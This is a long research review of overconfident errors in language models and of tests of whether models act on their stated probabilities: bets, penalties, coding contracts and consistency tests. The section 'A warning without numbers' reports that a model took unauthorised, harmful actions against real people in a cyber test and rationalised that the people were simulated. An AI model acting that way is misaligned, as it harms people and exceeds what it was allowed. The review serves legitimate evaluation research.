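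A model can also repeat an error because the prompt lacks a definition. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studied documents that give familiar words a special meaning. One contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list. Without that definition, GPT-5.6 Terra gave the wrong answer when asked whether a distributor must report a similar name that is not on the list. On 761 questions about an invented vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash made 229 errors and repeated 93 of them (41%) in all ten samples. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.62 for detecting errors. For common words with a new meaning, this fell to 0.56, and stated confidence scored 0.46, no better than guessing. Nothing in the text indicated that these words had a special meaning, so the model had no basis for lowering its confidence.

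Reasoning before answering reduces errors but makes the remaining ones more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping each model's weights the same. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the models were mostly wrong from 37% to 14%. But an evaluator who looks for errors by checking whether samples disagree will find a smaller proportion of those that remain. In the smaller model, a high token probability for the answer predicted that it was correct with reasoning off, but that it was wrong with reasoning on.

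Changing the prompt between samples can expose some repeated errors. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of 48 questions. Some of the agreement between samples before shuffling therefore came from the model favoring an option's letter regardless of its content.

### Confident captures in a chess variant

Most of this evidence comes from questions and answers. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, looked at confident errors in a chess variant where capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. The royal piece is the king at first, but from their fourth turn, players can secretly transfer royal status to another piece, and they can do so again 15 moves later. Both players see all the pieces, but neither knows which of the opponent's pieces is royal. With each move, the model also gave probabilities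 for which opposing piece was royal. The software logged every transfer, so Joshi could check these probabilities after the game.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played 80 games in two batches, always against the same simple program. Joshi selected the captures where the model had given the captured piece at least a 0.5 probability of being royal. The piece was royal in 0 of 22 such captures in the first batch and 1 of 40 in the second. The combined rate was 1 in 62, or 1.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 8.6%. Over all captures in the first batch, the model's Brier score was 0.145, while a forecast that gave every remaining opposing piece the same probability scored 0.020. The confident captures accounted for 99.3% of the gap between these scores, and for 98.7% of the corresponding gap in the second batch.

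Joshi tested four other configurations on much smaller samples.

| Model | Confident captures that were right |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, four times the output limit | 4 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 |

All four did better than Flash-Lite, but with so few captures the differences among them could easily be chance.

Identifying the royal piece may have been close to impossible. Once transfers were allowed, no predictor that Joshi tried reliably beat equal probabilities, not even one with full access to the game's internal state. Players also capture exposed pieces, which are less likely to be royal. A wrong guess is therefore not a serious failure, but a model that can't know which piece is royal should spread its probabilities instead of putting 0.5 or more on one piece.

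Another benchmark had already ranked Flash-Lite as the worst calibrated of 15 models, so the result may reflect a general fault of this model. Joshi replies that a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere, while nearly all the error here came from a few captures. But this is weak evidence against a general fault, because the scoring method partly causes that concentration. A wrong probability of 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared errors, while capturing a piece that the model hadn't named adds nothing unless the piece was royal. When the model named two or more candidates, 74% of its captures took a piece that was not among them.

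### What each remedy adds

A signal can catch a confident error only if it contains information that the agent lacked or did not use.

| Remedy | What it adds | When it shares the agent's blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| A second model | Knowledge from different training | Both models learned the same mistake, or both lack the same document |
| A reviewer told to look for faults | More work on the same evidence | The reviewer is the same model and finds no new evidence |
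| An internal probe | Information in the activations that doesn't reach the answer | The activations are the same for this error as for a correct answer |
| An external check | Facts from outside the models | The agent wrote the check from the same misunderstanding, or the check doesn't cover the fault |

A second model helps most when the two models make different mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares how similar a model's answers are to each other with how similar they are to other models' answers. If ten identical wrong answers have a similarity of 1 to each other but only 0.3 to the other models' answers, the difference of 0.7 is a sign of possible error that entropy would miss. On short factual questions, adding this difference to the model's own inconsistency raised AUROC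 from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method doesn't necessarily require more samples, since two answers from each of five small models worked better than ten from one. It is weaker on tasks such as summarizing, where good answers can differ widely.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) gives one model's answer to a second model and measures how improbable the text is under the second model, which doesn't have to produce its own answer. On exam questions, this measure detected errors better than the first model's entropy in 12 of 15 pairs of models.

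Estimates of how often models share errors differ greatly. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the errors Qwen2.5-14B always repeated were also always repeated by Llama 3.1-70B. Wu and Xiao found that DeepSeek V4 Flash got wrong 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Tan and colleagues required the same error in every sample on open questions, while Wu and Xiao counted any wrong choice on the same multiple-choice question. Wu and Xiao's models also all lacked the same definition, so a second model couldn't supply it.

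Voting among many models can also fail, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models agree more on wrong answers if they share a developer or an architecture, are similar in size, or are both accurate. The strongest available model from another developer is therefore a reasonable checker, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because accurate models tend to share errors.

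In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, telling AI reviewers to look for faults lowered their overconfidence but did not clearly help them tell good patches from bad ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* found that having models check their own answers helped a lot on science questions but less on questions about common misconceptions, where Qwen-7B's error rate when answering 80% of the questions fell only from 44% to 40%. Huang and colleagues tried five defences that need no retraining, including cautious prompts and asking the model to correct itself. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

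Arguing against another model can make a model more confident. In 2025, researchers had ten language models debate policy questions over three rounds and privately asked each model to estimate its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should average 50%. They averaged 73% at the start and 83% by the final round. Models that debated copies of themselves also became more confident, so believing the opponent was weaker can't explain the increase. An evaluator who uses debate to find errors should take the verdict from a separate judge and ignore the debaters' confidence.

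Tan and colleagues found that probes on the model's activations detect repeated errors better than entropy does. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes, and *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports 0.90 to 0.93. But *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence detected errors better than probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. The advantage of probes may therefore depend on the questions and on the confidence measure they are compared with.

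A probe can also detect a problem without predicting its consequences. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into chains of arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the corrupted chains with AUROCs above 0.98, but were near chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. For an agent, such a probe could show that an earlier step went wrong, but not whether the agent will recover. Tan and colleagues got their best results by combining probes on two models, and the second model helped most when it was larger and from a different family.

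An external check brings in facts that none of the models may have. When Wu and Xiao gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the source's definition of each word, its accuracy on the invented vocabulary rose from 70% to 97%. Definitions that the model wrote from its own knowledge raised accuracy only to 71%, and they turned almost as many right answers wrong as they corrected. In real contracts, though, adding the source's definitions left about half of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors uncorrected, perhaps because some definitions refer to other parts of the document.

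The usual external check for a coding agent is to run tests. If the agent writes the tests, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the fix and the tests, and the wrong fix will pass. Tests that someone else wrote from the original requirements avoid this, though they can still miss faults. A deployer should also run these checks on a random sample of confident actions, because checking only doubtful ones won't show how often the confident ones fail.

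## Testing whether actions follow the stated probability

A rule that sends an agent's doubtful actions to a person uses the agent's confidence, but it doesn't test whether the agent itself takes that confidence into account. An evaluator can test this by setting the gains and losses, obtaining a probability from the agent, working out which action is best given that probability, and checking whether the agent takes it. Three studies published between November 2025 and January 2026 did this with bets, penalties for wrong answers and paid contracts. Models often acted against their stated probabilities when given bets or penalties, but mostly acted on them when given contracts.

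### Bets against a market price

Pal and colleagues asked seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They obtained each probability both as a stated number and from the token probabilities of "T" and "F". They then gave each model an imaginary $100 and a market price, and told it to bet.

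Let q be the model's probability of "yes", and m the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is yes. "Yes" is the better bet when q is above m, and "no" when q is below m, so the price acts as the decision threshold. The best stake depends on the goal. A bettor who wants the highest expected amount of money puts everything on the better side. One who maximizes the expected logarithm of the money, which makes large losses hurt more, should follow the Kelly criterion and stake the share

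If an agent states a probability q for an event and the market price of a "yes" contract paying $1 is m dollars, the Kelly criterion tells it to bet a fraction of its bankroll equal to (q − m) / (1 − m) on "yes" if q > m, or (m − q) / m on "no" if q < m.

At a price of 0.454, a model with a probability of 0.554 should put $18.30 on "yes".

Pal and colleagues measured the distance in dollars between each bet and the best bet given the model's own probability. With the logarithmic goal, most models were further from their best bet than an agent that never bets would be. The direction of the bet is a fairer measure because it ignores errors in size. Each model bet on the side its probability favoured in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet on the other side in most cases.

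One objection is that the market price is itself evidence. It reflects forecasts from at least a hundred people on each question, so a sensible forecaster would move towards it. It is also unclear what the models were told about the market. According to the main text, the prompt stressed that the market was fair, in which case no bet has a positive expected value and a model should abandon its own forecast. But the sample prompt in the appendix calls the market "inefficient" and asks for a fresh estimate.

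Moving towards the price can't reverse a bet, though. Suppose a model starts at 0.7, is shown a price of 0.454 and moves three quarters of the way, to about 0.516. "Yes" is still the better bet, and only the stake changes, from $45 to $11. The objection can therefore explain bets of the wrong size but not bets on the wrong side. If a model adopts the price completely, both sides have the same expected return. Because the prompt required a bet, such a model would match its earlier probability about half the time, which could lower the match rate to 50% but not below it.

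A rate below 50% needs another explanation. Models may be betting on the outcome they think more likely instead of the one that is underpriced. If q is 0.3 and m is 0.1, "yes" is the good bet, because a ticket worth 30 cents costs 10, but "no" is more likely. A model that makes this mistake, and whose probabilities are less extreme than the market's, would bet the wrong way almost every time. Pal and colleagues checked that the models could bet correctly on a fair coin priced at 0.25 or 0.75. All except Gemma 2 always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also staked the right amount. But neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so this check could not have revealed the mistake.

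The models may also have revised their estimates before betting, since they could see the price and reason first, while the researchers compared each bet with a probability obtained separately. An evaluator could avoid this problem by having the model state its estimate in the same reply as the bet and comparing the two. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a probability obtained in advance is a poor guide to a model's bets, but not that models bet against what they believe at the time.

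Pal and colleagues also compared the models' calibration with how closely their bets matched their beliefs. The rank correlations ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the goal and on how the probability was obtained. With only seven models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant.

### Defending an answer under challenge

In another experiment by Pal and colleagues, a model answers a question and a user objects, for example by saying the answer is incorrect. The researchers record whether the model keeps its answer and separately measure its confidence in the original answer. The questions cover the output of short programs, obscure facts (SimpleQA), graduate-level science and school mathematics.

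Confidence alone doesn't determine how the model should respond to an objection, because the objection is also evidence. Suppose users object to 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. After an objection, a confidence of 0.8 should fall to 0.57, and the model should keep its answer. A confidence of 0.6 should fall to 0.33, and the model should reconsider. If users objected at random, neither confidence should change. Since the user's reliability is unknown, Pal and colleagues only required that the model keep confident answers at least as often as doubtful ones. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between a group's confidence and the share of answers kept. The correlation is +1 if the share rises with every step in confidence and −1 if it falls with every step.

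Averaged over the four sets of questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44, all with confidence measured from token probabilities. Llama's score depended on the measure of confidence. On SimpleQA, it was +0.64 with repeated sampling and −0.89 with token probabilities. Llama's behaviour was the same in both calculations, so an apparent conflict between belief and action can come from the measure of belief.

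With ten groups, a correlation of up to about 0.65 in either direction can arise by chance. The score also doesn't measure how often the model gives in. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a fairly high 0.75 on SimpleQA but kept only 24% of its correct answers. An agent like this would count as consistent even though it would usually abandon a correct conclusion when someone objected.

### Penalties for wrong answers

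Wang and colleagues built their test, RiskEval, around the decision threshold. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and "ABSTAIN" scores zero. The model must also state its confidence. The researchers varied λ from 0.1 to 100 and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They tested ten models on school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA) and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

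Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.8 when the penalty is 10. The threshold is 10/11 = 0.909, so the model should abstain. If it answers, its expected score is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2.

Abstaining would have scored zero, so answering has an expected loss of 1.2 points, based on the model's own confidence. This expected loss is the regret. For any decision on the wrong side of the threshold τ, regret equals (1 + λ) × |c − τ|, where c is the confidence. Dividing by 1 + λ gives the normalized regret, here 0.109, which can be compared across penalties.

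Policy consistency is the share of decisions that fall on the right side of the threshold. It counts small and large mistakes equally. At a penalty of 5, the threshold is 0.833. Answering at a stated probability of 0.8 is therefore inconsistent, but the expected loss is only 0.2 points.

The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was 100 and the threshold 0.99, and their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. On the two harder sets, policy consistency was high up to a penalty of 5 and dropped sharply from 10. This drop is what one would expect if the models' behaviour never changed, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a shift into unstable behaviour. On Humanity's Last Exam, eight of the ten models had a mean confidence between 0.76 and 0.94. As the penalty rises from 5 to 10, the threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.91 and passes much of that range, so answering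 is no longer consistent with the models' confidence.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. The table gives results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ, so a wrong answer scores close to −1. Always abstaining scores 0.

| Model | Mean confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Score, model decides | Score, external threshold |
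|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 0.47 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.91 | 0.84 | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

The external threshold improved the score of every model, by 0.31 to 0.69, but all ten still did worse than if they had never answered. Their stated confidence was so badly calibrated that enough wrong answers were above the threshold to make the total negative. Most of the gain came from answering less, which a deployer could have achieved without asking for a probability. On GPQA, where calibration was better, three models finished slightly above zero at these penalties. On GSM8K, the threshold made little difference, and it slightly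 lowered the score of GPT-5-nano, which was underconfident there.

The table also shows that overconfidence improves policy consistency, which is a weakness of the measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency because it often stated a confidence above the threshold, so answering counted as the correct decision. GPT-5-nano was fairly well calibrated on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.09, but at high penalties only 0.5% of its decisions were consistent. A model that answered every question and always claimed certainty would score 100%. Evaluators should therefore never report policy consistency without a measure of calibration.

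The main objection to RiskEval is to its instructions. The prompt describes the model as an expert test-taker and includes a request for its "best answer", which is close to an instruction to answer. The model also has to work out for itself the confidence threshold below which it should abstain. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to use the stated confidence and abstain when it was too low. This changed almost nothing, but the prompt still included the request for a best answer. A model may also give imaginary points little weight, which is not a problem for tests that assume no particular gains and losses.

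### Stating the threshold outright

If the arithmetic is the obstacle, putting the threshold in the prompt should help. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold t. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining t, so the best choices were the same as when an error loses t/(1 − t) points. In half the tests, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

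| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the extra line made the models abstain far more often, while changing the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less as the threshold rose, when they should have abstained more. Some declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with acting on any fixed belief. On average, the models made such reversals on 13.5% of questions, and one version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. With the line, the models made few reversals but declined nearly every question.

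Moon also supplied the probability. The prompt contained the model's own answer, the chance that it was correct (for instance 70%) and the threshold, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average score was 0.04. It rose to 0.18 when Moon posed the same choice without any question or answer. Pal and colleagues' models likewise bet well on a coin toss and badly on real questions. In both studies, how well models did on an abstract exercise was a poor guide to how they acted on real questions.

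After Moon recalibrated P(True) on questions with known answers, an external threshold did better than the models' own decisions at t = 0.5. The threshold let through 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right. With the extra line in the prompt, the models answered only 7% of the questions, got 82% of those right, and scored lower overall. At t = 0.75, the external threshold had no clear advantage. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to a set about less well-known subjects, the external threshold did worse at t = 0.75 than always abstaining. As with Wang and colleagues' results, an external threshold controls how often an agent acts, but the probabilities must be accurate for acting to be worthwhile.

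### Contracts for writing code

In each trial, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine contracts, one at a time, each to write a short Python function. A correct function earned $1 and a faulty one lost $1. For each offer, the model gave its probability of success and then "YES" or "NO" in the same reply. If it accepted, it wrote the function and learned whether it had passed. The prompt included everything that had happened so far.

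The researchers chose half the tasks from 271 that every model had solved beforehand and half from 193 that every model had failed. A model that accepted or declined every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. They ran 512 trials per model, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

With equal gains and losses, an agent that maximizes expected profit should accept whenever its probability is above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues didn't hold the models to this figure. They grouped the contracts by how much the model had earned so far, found the threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts in each group, and counted how many decisions it predicted. The share was close to 100% for every model. The thresholds were also consistent with a preference for more money over less. If T is the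 threshold at wealth w, and u(w) is how much the model values that wealth, then

T × u(w + 1) + (1 − T) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 before the model has earned anything. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −2.33, so losing a dollar matters 2.33 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse by this measure.

The models earned little by acting on their probabilities, because the probabilities were too high. After eight rounds, every model still expected to succeed on more than half the contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more selective and by the fifth contract was accepting about half the offers, the ideal share. Its profit rose, although it was no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to decline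 more offers and earned more.

Fitting the threshold to the choices makes this test easy to pass. A model that accepts 90% of the contracts in a group will score at least 90% even if its probabilities are random, because a threshold below all of them predicts "accept" every time. The average also gives equal weight to each level of wealth, including extreme levels with few contracts, where a fitted threshold can match the choices by chance. The model also wrote its decision right after its probability, so the two may agree only because the model kept its answer consistent.

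A fitted threshold also doesn't show whether a model is cautious or exaggerates its chances of success. A model that states 0.75 when it expects to succeed half the time, and accepts only above 0.75, makes the same choices as an accurate model with a threshold of 0.5. Barkan and colleagues interpret a high threshold as risk aversion, but it could equally reflect exaggerated probabilities. The prompt's instruction to decline any contract the models weren't confident about may also have contributed to high thresholds.

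### Why the results disagree

The designs differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Loss relative to gain | Threshold in the prompt? | How the model declines | Probability and decision in one reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues, bets | Set by the market price | Yes, as the price | It must bet on one side | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.1 to 100 | No | Writes "ABSTAIN" instead of an answer | Yes |
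| Moon, main comparison | 1 to 9 | Yes | Writes that it abstains | No |
| Barkan and colleagues | 1 | No | Writes "NO" in a required field | Yes, probability first |

Much of the conflict arises because the studies varied and measured different things. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes the same and let each model have its own threshold. Wang and colleagues' models would have passed that test, because at any single penalty, a model that always answers follows a threshold of zero perfectly. The failure appears only when the penalty changes and the threshold doesn't. RiskEval also found that most decisions matched the models' confidence at low penalties. The results are therefore compatible. Models may act on their probabilities when the stakes are even but fail to adjust when mistakes are penalized much more heavily.

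Giving the model the threshold is not enough to fix this, since Pal and colleagues' models were given the price and Moon's were given the threshold. Having the model state its confidence is not enough either, since Wang and colleagues' models stated theirs in the same reply as the answer. But the order may matter. In the contracts, the model gave a number before it decided. RiskEval's prompt mentioned the answer first, and a model that has already written an answer can no longer use its confidence to decide whether to give one.

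The form of the choice probably matters too. A contract offer requires a "YES" or a "NO", and neither is the default. In RiskEval, to abstain, the model must depart from its usual practice of answering questions. Such details can have a large effect. Moon's extra line, for example, raised abstention by about 70 points at every threshold.

Model strength only partly explains whether models act on their stated probabilities. Every model passed Barkan and colleagues' test, including the small ones. Larger models respond more to a stated threshold. In Moon's test with a supplied probability, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.46, far above the small models' average of 0.04, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed how often it abstained on its own answers by only 3 points. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more when the prompt set a higher threshold, but still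 departed from the rule. The experiments with bets, contracts and RiskEval all used models released in 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how the strongest current models would behave.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by offering one model the same contracts with losses of $1, $4 and $9. The thresholds that maximize expected profit would then be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, respectively. A risk-averse agent could have higher thresholds, but they should still rise with the loss. The evaluator could also ask for the probability before the decision in half the trials and after it in the rest, to measure how much the order affects the results.

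### How grading can teach models to answer

Models may fail to adjust because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary tests never penalize a guess. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of a test's 100 questions. One admits ignorance on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. Developers who choose between models by such scores will keep the one that guesses. Training that rewards only correct answers also favours guessing, which is the best policy when λ is zero.

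This explains why models answer by default. It may also explain why they respond so little to a stated penalty, because a model that has always been graded by the same rule has had no reason to learn what a different rule requires. The evidence for this is indirect, since none of these experiments compared models that differed only in how they were graded during training. Moon's results also show that the habit of answering is easy to override. One line about the reply format made small models decline almost everything, so they were able to decline but did not use the threshold to decide when to do so.

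Moon summarizes a trial in which Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold in the test, as they had proposed. Four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

Training may be able to make a model's actions follow its stated probability. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, using recalibrated P(True) to decide which it should do. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold not used in training, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, this version went back to answering 93% of the questions.

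### A warning without numbers

The UK AI Security Institute studied a similar gap after an incident in one of its security tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people, in nine of 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often went ahead even where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express) reports that telling the model the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the rate of harmful action. As with raising the penalty in RiskEval, a change that should have altered the model's decision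 did not. But the model gave no probability and the researchers set no gains and losses, so nobody can compute a threshold or how far the model was from it. The model may have given harm too little weight, or it may have held a different belief when it acted. In its reasoning, it frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated.

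## Testing consistency without knowing what the agent wants

Suppose the coding agent gives a fix a 0.85 probability of working but asks a person anyway. If a failed fix loses four times as much as a working one gains, the threshold for applying the fix without asking is 0.8, so asking looks inconsistent. But the agent may be more averse to outages than the evaluator assumed, and if its own threshold is above 0.85, asking is consistent with its belief. Stating the gains and losses in the prompt, as in RiskEval and the contract experiment, only helps if the model adopts them.

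Yamin and colleagues (February 2026, later revised) ask whether any preferences could explain an agent's actions if its stated probabilities were its real beliefs. The evaluator needs a set of cases with known outcomes, and for each case asks the agent for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither answer can influence the other. The data must then satisfy two conditions, sufficiency and monotonicity.

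### Sufficiency: the action should reveal nothing more about the outcome

An agent that acts on its beliefs uses the details of a case only to form a belief. For a given belief, any variation in its choices is random. So if the stated probability is the agent's belief, an evaluator who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the outcome from the agent's action.

Suppose the coding agent gives 200 fixes a probability of 0.7. It deploys 100 of them and asks a person about the other 100. Under sufficiency, fixes in the two groups should work about equally often. Instead, 90 of the deployed fixes work and only 50 of the others do. The agent is perfectly calibrated, since 140 of the 200 fixes work, but its choices help predict which fixes work even though it gave them all the same probability. A general preference for caution can't explain this, because it would make the agent deploy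 fewer fixes without helping it pick the ones that work.

We can express the failure as a prediction error. Someone who knows only the 0.7 predicts the outcomes with a mean squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Someone who also knows the action can predict 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for the other, which lowers the error by 19%, to (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. Recalibration can't produce this reduction, just as it can't add resolution.

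An agent can fail sufficiency without hiding anything. It may believe 0.9 about some fixes and 0.5 about others but report 0.7 for both because it rounds, or because its answers vary from one conversation to the next. In the experiments by Yamin and colleagues, a model's probability for the same patient typically had a standard deviation of about 0.10 across repetitions. Averaging the repetitions would reduce this variation.

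An agent can also fail the test because its preferences differ between cases. Suppose it is especially careful with payment software, and fixes to payment software fail more often, but its stated probabilities don't reflect that. When it states 0.7, it will ask about the payment fixes and deploy the rest, so its actions will predict the outcomes. Yamin and colleagues deliberately count this as information the agent has, because if preferences could depend on every detail of a case, some set of preferences would explain any behaviour. An agent can only fail this way when its stated probability leaves out something about the case that predicts the outcome.

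### Monotonicity: choices should move with the probability

An agent that acts at random and reports random numbers satisfies sufficiency, because neither its actions nor its reports are related to the outcome. The evaluator must therefore also check that the probabilities affect the choices. This is simple with two actions, because the agent should deploy a fix more often when the probability that it works is higher. An agent that deploys 20% of its fixes at a probability of 0.5, 70% at 0.7 and 40% at 0.9 fails this check. Assuming that it wants its fixes to fail would not explain the pattern either, because the share would then fall throughout, and here it rises before it falls.

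When an agent has more than two actions to choose from, the share of a single action may rise and fall without the agent being inconsistent. For example, a medical agent might be able to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer.

| Stated probability of disease | Rules it out | Defers | Diagnoses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Deferring is most common in the middle, as it should be. To handle such cases, let d be how much more an action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Monotonicity requires the average

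m(p) = Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ

never to fall as the stated probability p rises, where qₐ(p) is the share of cases in which the agent takes action a. The evaluator doesn't know the values of d, so a computer searches for the ones that fit best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is a margin, the smallest step in m between neighbouring groups. In the table, setting d to 0 for ruling out, 0.57 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing gives a margin of 0.33. The coding agent that deploys 20%, 70% and then 40% has a margin of −0.3, and a negative margin means that no preferences fit.

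This test is fairly easy to pass because the computer chooses the values after seeing the data. It also doesn't require a sharp threshold, so an agent whose choices shift only slightly with its probabilities can pass.

### What passing the tests establishes

The theory behind both conditions covers agents that don't always pick the best action. Such an agent chooses its probabilities q of taking each action so as to maximize

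Σₐ qₐVₐ − C(q),

where Vₐ is the expected value of action a under the agent's belief and C is a penalty that can make it spread its choices. One form of C gives an agent that picks better actions more often but sometimes picks worse ones. Another penalizes departures from a default way of behaving, much as developers do when they train language models after the initial stage of predicting text. Sufficiency also holds for agents that weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities, as psychologists find that people do.

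Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and monotonicity are together all that an evaluator can test using only probabilities, actions and outcomes, without assuming anything about the agent's preferences. If the data satisfy both, some agent of this general kind that sincerely holds the stated probabilities would have produced exactly the same data. If either fails, no such agent could have produced the data.

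The theorem also shows that an agent can pass the tests while misreporting its beliefs. Suppose it halves every probability, reporting 0.4 when it believes 0.8. The halved numbers contain the same information and are in the same order, so both conditions still hold. To the evaluator, the agent looks like one that believes 0.4 and is very keen to deploy. The tests check what information the stated probabilities carry and how they rank the cases, but not whether they are too high or too low. Checking that requires a calibration test or known gains and losses. Yamin and colleagues say that passing doesn't rule out deliberate deception by a sophisticated agent.

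### Results on four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models judged whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or infant colic. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real records, and the fever and colic cases came from probability models built by a pediatrics expert. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The models said whether they could make a diagnosis and what they would choose if they had to. The researchers converted these answers into a decision of "ill", "healthy" or "defer". They specified no gains or losses for these decisions.

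All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, a statistical test of whether the action carried extra information about the outcome. The table shows the monotonicity margin and how much the action improved predictions.

| Model | Improvement, average | Improvement, range over tasks | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 0% to 18% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 1% to 10% | 0.06 |
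| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | −3% to 22% | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 5% to 30% | 0.07 |

The failures were small on average for every model except Llama, though on heart disease they were at least 10% for all four. The improvement was statistically reliable in only eight of the 16 combinations. These eight are more reliable evidence than the test that all 16 failed, which may overstate the failures. Each patient appears five times with the same outcome, so a model that repeats its diagnosis can create an apparent link between diagnosis and outcome. Yamin and colleagues guarded against this in the prediction test by keeping each patient's repetitions together, but they describe no such precaution for the other test.

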